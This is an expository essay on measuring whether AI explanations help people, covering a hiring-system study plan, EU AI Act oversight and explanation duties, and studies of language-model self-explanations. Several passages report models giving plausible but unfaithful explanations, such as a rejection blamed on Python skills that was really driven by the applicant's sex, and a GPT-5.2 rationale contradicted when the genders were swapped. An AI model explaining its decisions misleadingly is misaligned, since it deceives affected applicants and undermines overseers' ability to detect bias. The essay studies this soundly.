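Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, come closest to measuring everything at once. They had 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers use a dashboard that showed how fairly an algorithm suggested vacancies to different groups. The researchers used artificial data with built-in biases so they could check the answers. Participants also took a nine-question test on the dashboard and its four measures of fairness, with written answers worth almost half the points.

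Most participants found the most disadvantaged group, but their median test score was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterward. Time spent on the tasks was the only significant predictor of finding that group. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their prior familiarity with the subject, not their test scores.

The task that researchers could mark right or wrong needed understanding least, so the results don't show that understanding is unnecessary. The dashboard combined the four measures into one fairness score for each group, so people could find the worst-off group by looking for a low number. They also chose how much each measure counted toward that score. Someone who doesn't know what the measures mean can't make that choice sensibly, but researchers can't mark it right or wrong because it depends on a person's values.

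Other recent experiments measured decisions alongside ratings. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people classified 78.0% of items correctly without an AI helper, 79.0% when they saw its decisions, and 82.5% when they also saw its confidence. Their ratings of how well they understood the helper didn't differ significantly between groups. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that counterfactual explanations helped people with their task but scored poorly on satisfaction and simplicity. A company that relied on ratings would have had no reason to show the confidence scores and might have dropped the counterfactuals.

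Understanding can take time to affect what people do. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), people who had read documentation about an AI teammate understood its design more accurately than those who had not, but eight of them said they needed one or two rounds with the teammate before they could use the information. A study that measures only early decisions could therefore miss the benefit of an explanation that helps people later.

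### A study plan for the hiring system

The company needs different measures for the applicant and the manager because they need different abilities. A workable plan has three parts, each of which compares real explanations with placebo explanations and with no explanation.

The applicant wants to do better next time, so her part of the study tests intervening. The researchers recruit 300 job seekers and put 100 in each group. Each person gets ten rejected applications and may change one of five facts in each, but only one of those changes would earn an interview. All five facts must be things people can change, such as whether they have completed a course, rather than a past employment gap. Someone who guesses will succeed twice in ten tries on average. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a similar task in which the user may change only one fact to get a different prediction.

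A counterfactual explanation may simply name the winning change. That is no defect if the company wants people to be able to follow its advice, but half of the applications should come without explanations, to show whether anything carries over. If success rates within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is:

1.96 × √(20² / 100 + 20² / 100) = 5.5 percentage points

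That is precise enough to detect an improvement worth having.

The manager's part tests error detection and reliance, so the researchers first have to decide what counts as an error. The company knows how well the people it hired have done, but not how the people it rejected would have done. For a test like the earlier one, where half of the 40 scores are wrong, the simplest solution is to plant mistakes. For example, the researchers could enter eight years' experience as three, while the CV the manager sees shows the true figure. She marks the scores she thinks are wrong and also makes the decisions needed for the two reliance ratios.

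Suppose that managers without explanations flag 9 of the 20 wrong scores and 4 of the 20 correct ones, and managers with explanations flag 13 and 8. Managers with explanations catch four more errors but also flag four more correct scores, so the gap between the two rates is 25 percentage points in both groups. They are more suspicious but no better at telling correct scores from wrong ones. If 10 of 200 scores were wrong in ordinary use, the explanations would lead a manager to catch about two more errors and to question 38 more correct scores.

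A second round should contain only a few errors and run under normal time pressure, with no instruction to read the explanations, because users are likely to become less attentive when mistakes are rare.

Ratings can't replace this test. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked applicants, first without explanations and then with one of three kinds. Average ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with every kind. Scores on five factual questions about the dashboard generally did not rise, and among managers who knew little about AI, counterfactuals lowered them from 2.93 to 2.36. Managers who rated their own knowledge of AI highly improved from 1.98 to 3.35 when they saw the most important features. But 1.98 is barely better than guessing and well below the scores of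 similar managers in the other groups, so some of that gain may have occurred because the first score was low by chance.

Ratings belong in the third part, where acceptance is itself the aim. A company may reasonably want to know whether rejected applicants find its hiring process acceptable, since those who don't may never apply again. It could use the method in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), where participants compared pairs of hiring systems and rated how acceptable each one was. The systems differed in six respects, including the error rate, the right to appeal and whether applicants got a "meaningful explanation". This method measures how much people value the promise of an explanation, so to learn what they think of an actual explanation, the company would have to show them one.

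In a 30-person test of a job recommender, *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) found that users' opinions barely changed whether the explanations were genuine or random nonsense. If the hiring study's placebic group gave much the same ratings as applicants who received genuine explanations, the company could say that applicants like to receive an explanation, but not that they like what its explanations tell them.

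| Possible result | What the company could conclude | What would remain open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with real explanations find the winning change more often | The explanations help people improve applications to this system | Whether applicants can recognize an unfair rejection |
| Managers flag more wrong scores and no more sound ones | The explanations help managers assess scores | Whether managers would notice other kinds of error, such as a bias against women |
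| Managers decide better but don't detect more errors | The explanations are useful at the system's present accuracy | Whether they would still be useful if the system got worse |
| Applicants find the process more acceptable with real explanations than with placebic ones | The content of the explanations matters to applicants | Whether the explanations are true or the process is fair |

### What the EU AI Act requires

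In the European Union, the company also has legal duties to both people. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes many systems used in employment as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

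According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand an explanation from a company that bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

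The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and others in the same legal category. It didn't postpone Article 86, so that article has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113*.

An applicant may find it hard to use Article 86 before the end of 2027, because the rules that classify hiring systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. The amended law also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed date, unless the design changes significantly afterward. The law firm Cuatrecasas calls this a grace period in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A company with an older system could argue that the exemption covers Article 86 as well.

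Neither article mentions satisfaction or trust, and neither sets a pass mark for a test. But Article 14 refers to people who "properly understand" a system and "correctly interpret" its output, and a manager can fail to do either while rating her own understanding highly. High ratings would therefore be poor evidence of compliance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that because the law requires effective oversight, a provider has to check whether its measures against automation bias work. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers would require something so expensive.

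The planted-error test would be good evidence on several of these points, but not all. A manager who spots every wrong score still can't oversee the system effectively if her boss forbids her to overrule it. Some questions also have no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below a common 80% threshold for fairness, but the difference is one person, and an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. The company can't mark that judgment wrong in a test unless it has already decided which standard applies.

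Records from real use would help, and the law firm DLA Piper recommends that companies record and analyze every override. A record with no overrides could mean that the system made no mistakes or that managers approved whatever they saw, and the planted errors would help to tell these apart. Official technical standards may eventually settle what counts as enough. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), providers who follow the standards will be presumed to comply. If a standard included a user test, passing the test would carry legal weight that it doesn't have now.

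For Article 86, the study plan's intervening test measures the wrong ability. The Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by DATUREX as *Recital 171*, call for an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer group BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), also wants EU guidelines to tie explanations to ways of obtaining redress. An applicant who knows which course to take next year may still not know that the system rejected her over an employment gap she never had. To test whether people can spot such mistakes, the company could give volunteers a set of rejections, half of them based on a mistake of this kind, and ask which ones they would challenge and why.

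Ratings have a small role here, because applicants who call an explanation confusing give evidence that it isn't clear. But neither ratings nor test scores can settle an individual complaint. The right belongs to each applicant, so an applicant who received a false explanation has grounds to complain even if 95% of the volunteers understood theirs.

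## Explanations written by language models

A false explanation is hard to spot when it is well written. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can reject a job applicant and then write her an explanation that avoids jargon and mentions details of her career. It can also answer her follow-up questions. But the explanation is another output of the model, and it may not describe what produced the rejection.

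In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues distinguish plausibility from correctness. An explanation is plausible if people find it factually right and logically coherent. In an example from a presentation by Chen and colleagues, a model rejects a woman for a software job and explains that "She has limited proficiency in Python and Java." This is plausible, and true of her, but it is an incorrect explanation if the model rejected her because she is a woman. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues had already criticized researchers for scoring models' explanations by their similarity to human ones, which rewards plausibility.

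Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from explainable AI (XAI) methods such as SHAP, with and without a language model's description. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and ratings rose most among people with the least experience of XAI. The experiment didn't test whether the descriptions helped people understand the charts better.

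### Predicting a model's other answers

Chen and colleagues test explanations for counterfactual simulatability, which adapts counterfactual simulation to prose. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and other language models write related questions. A reader infers from the explanation how the model would answer each one, or decides that the explanation doesn't give enough information to tell. The researchers then ask the model the questions.

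GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also answer that pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered that it isn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave the reader a wrong idea of how the model would answer a related question.

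Two measures summarize the results:

precision = inferences that match the model's answers / all inferences the explanation supports

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions that the explanation settles

Suppose a language model rejects an applicant and explains that it turns down anyone with only basic Python. The researchers try four other applications:

| Application | What the reader infers | What the model decides |
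| --- | --- | --- |
| The same applicant, but a man | Reject | Interview |
| The same applicant, but aged 45 | Reject | Reject |
| A sales manager with basic Python | Reject | Reject |
| A Python expert without a degree | Cannot tell | Interview |

The explanation doesn't settle the last case, so precision is 2/3. If the three remaining pairs of applications have similarities of 0.8, 0.35 and 0.35, their average is 0.5, and generality is also 0.5. An explanation that covered only near-copies of the original application would have low generality even if every inference were right.

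The first application matters most because it shows that the applicant's sex affected the decision. Without it, precision would have been 100%. A high score therefore means little unless the questions include the changes people worry about.

The original results concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are now dated. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, the inferences people drew from the explanations were right about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% of the time for GPT-4. These rates differed little between explanations in which the model reasoned step by step before answering (chain of thought) and those in which it justified its answer afterward. Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

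Plausibility and precision were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about .02. Both measures were noisy, partly because each explanation's precision was based on only a few questions. Noise would weaken a real correlation, but probably not to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models' behavior easier to predict.

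Explanations of open-ended answers are harder to test, because we can't expect a reader to guess a whole summary word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), Limpijankit and colleagues therefore split each explanation of a news summary or medical suggestion into claims and had people judge each claim separately.

### How much newer models' explanations help

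Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. They tested 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on short descriptions of people, such as patients or employees who might leave their jobs. Five other language models saw a model's answer for one person and predicted its answer for another who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

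normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, or 33%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading": all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them.

One misleading case resembles that of the rejected programmer. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. This case wasn't typical. In predictions of people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not.

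Much of the gain depended little on a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The differences for other families were smaller still. A good reason for an answer helps predict how any model that reasons sensibly will answer.

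Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the same with three smaller models that answered questions about a text. A language model predicted the smaller models' answers to other questions about the same text. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly right predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while justifications written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. But one model's reasoning also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for its own, so most of the useful information was probably about the text rather than about the model.

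A fixed template that named the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When a language model turned the attribution results into a more fluent sentence, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, possibly because the model's short version left out useful details.

These averages may not apply when a model does something strange, which is when people most want an explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find unexpected behavior and edit the prompts until it changed. Google's Gemma model, for instance, gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Another language model tried to predict the effects of such edits. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't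 help it predict them better than it did from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues also found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from a model's visible reasoning.

### Language models in place of people

All the predictors in these 2026 experiments were language models, which can answer thousands of questions in a day at little cost. Chen and colleagues first checked whether GPT-4 could stand in for people. On the yes-or-no questions, it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another (0.49 against 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But these people had passed an entrance test and were following detailed rules about what an explanation implies, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 can stand in for less careful readers, such as a manager who skims a paragraph.

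In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people and language models a similar task. Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The language models' accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger one. The language models' averages cover more questions and more models than the people's, so the gap is approximate, but it is very large. On the questions that people answered, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

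A researcher with only the language models' results would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful. For people, they mainly increased confidence.

Evidence that language models can stand in for human participants comes from repeating whole user studies with them. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one explainable AI user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five studies for 14 models and reported an average correlation of .65 with the human findings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

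That figure is less impressive than it looks, because three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank. Three of the six possible orders have a correlation of at least .5 with the right one, so random ranking would reach .5 half the time. The fourth study tested whether models, like people, were less willing to follow advice that demanded bigger changes, and didn't compare their rankings with people's. The best evidence comes from the fifth, in which models read one of six versions of a film recommendation and rated how likely they would be to watch the film. Their ratings had an average correlation of .76 with people's. But the human study dates from 2000, and its results may have been in the models' training data.

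Stand-ins can also be too good at a task. In one of the text classification tasks that Kenny and colleagues adapted, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their results. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites earlier work that found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated participants answer more accurately than real people. Stand-ins' judgments can also lack depth. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that this was partly why GPT-4o didn't accurately simulate the behavior of 30 people.

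When a language model predicts better with an explanation than without it, the explanation contains information that bears on the answers. People can't learn from an explanation without such information, but its presence doesn't show that they can find, remember or use it. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's weights, which contain everything needed to reproduce its outputs but which nobody can read. A long, accurate explanation of the hiring system could help a language model predict its decisions but be useless to a manager with 200 applications to review.

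An explanation that doesn't improve a language model's performance may still help a person, because the model may already have learned what the explanation would teach them. When a language model rates an explanation 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, it is at best predicting how people would rate it, and researchers can check that prediction only by asking people.

Language models that stand in for people are therefore best used to narrow the choice of explanations. *ConSim* (2025), which uses them as stand-ins, presents the results as an approximation that can justify later studies with people, and Kenny and colleagues give similar advice. If a company had 20 versions of an explanation, it could use language models to pick the three most promising and test those on managers. It should also test one or two of the rejected versions, in case the models discarded one that people find useful.

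### Judging a system that cannot see color

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether written explanations help people notice what a system can't do. They secretly gave systems that answer questions about pictures some of the pictures in black and white, while participants always saw the color version. When asked what season a picture showed, one system answered "summer" for the color version but "fall" for the black-and-white version, explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry.

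Of the 160 participants, half saw only answers and half saw answers with explanations. Each judged 32 cases, rating from 1 to 5 whether the system could recognize colors, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. Sieker and colleagues chose cases that the system had answered correctly in color and wrongly in black and white. These were the average ratings for the black-and-white cases, across all the systems and sets of pictures:

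| What people rated | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing colors | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognizing shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognizing materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understanding the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating. Some of the increases may have been justified, because the systems could still detect shapes. The rating for color should have fallen or stayed the same, but it rose by almost half a point. The explanations probably misled people by naming colors that the systems had inferred from the question or the scene, such as green for trees.

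"Illusion" is a strong word for ratings that stayed below 3, since most people could see that the answers were wrong. Explanations also slightly widened the gap between the ratings for shapes and colors, from 0.43 to 0.57 points. Participants saw cases from several systems, some with the fault and some without, in mixed order, so they had little chance to learn any one system's weakness. Someone who used the same faulty system every day might notice that it kept getting colors wrong. The systems were also far weaker than current chatbots, whose explanations might be more accurate or simply more persuasive.

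### Understanding a topic or understanding the chatbot

People also ask chatbots to explain things other than the chatbots' own answers. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment on whether this strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil had found for everyday objects. In the experiment, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. A poster by Aslanov (2025) on an experiment with the same design and number of students gives "How do zippers work?" as an example question.

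One group of students asked the questions to a customized version of ChatGPT, which returned prepared answers. A second group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a third received nothing. All the students then wrote explanations and rated them. The chatbot group had the largest gap between its predictions and its later ratings, and its explanations were less accurate than those of the group that read the texts directly.

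Because the texts were identical, the difference must have come from how students obtained them, or from chance. Asking a chatbot may have made students feel that the knowledge was their own, or made them read less carefully. The comparison of written explanations is more useful because it doesn't depend on students' opinions of themselves.

The experiment measured how well students understood zippers and similar topics, not whether they understood ChatGPT. A student could have learned exactly how a zipper works without being able to predict anything ChatGPT would say next. Similarly, an applicant who asks a chatbot why employers dislike employment gaps may overrate her knowledge of hiring. To find out whether she understands the chatbot, a researcher would have to ask her to predict how it would answer if her gap were shorter or if she were a man.
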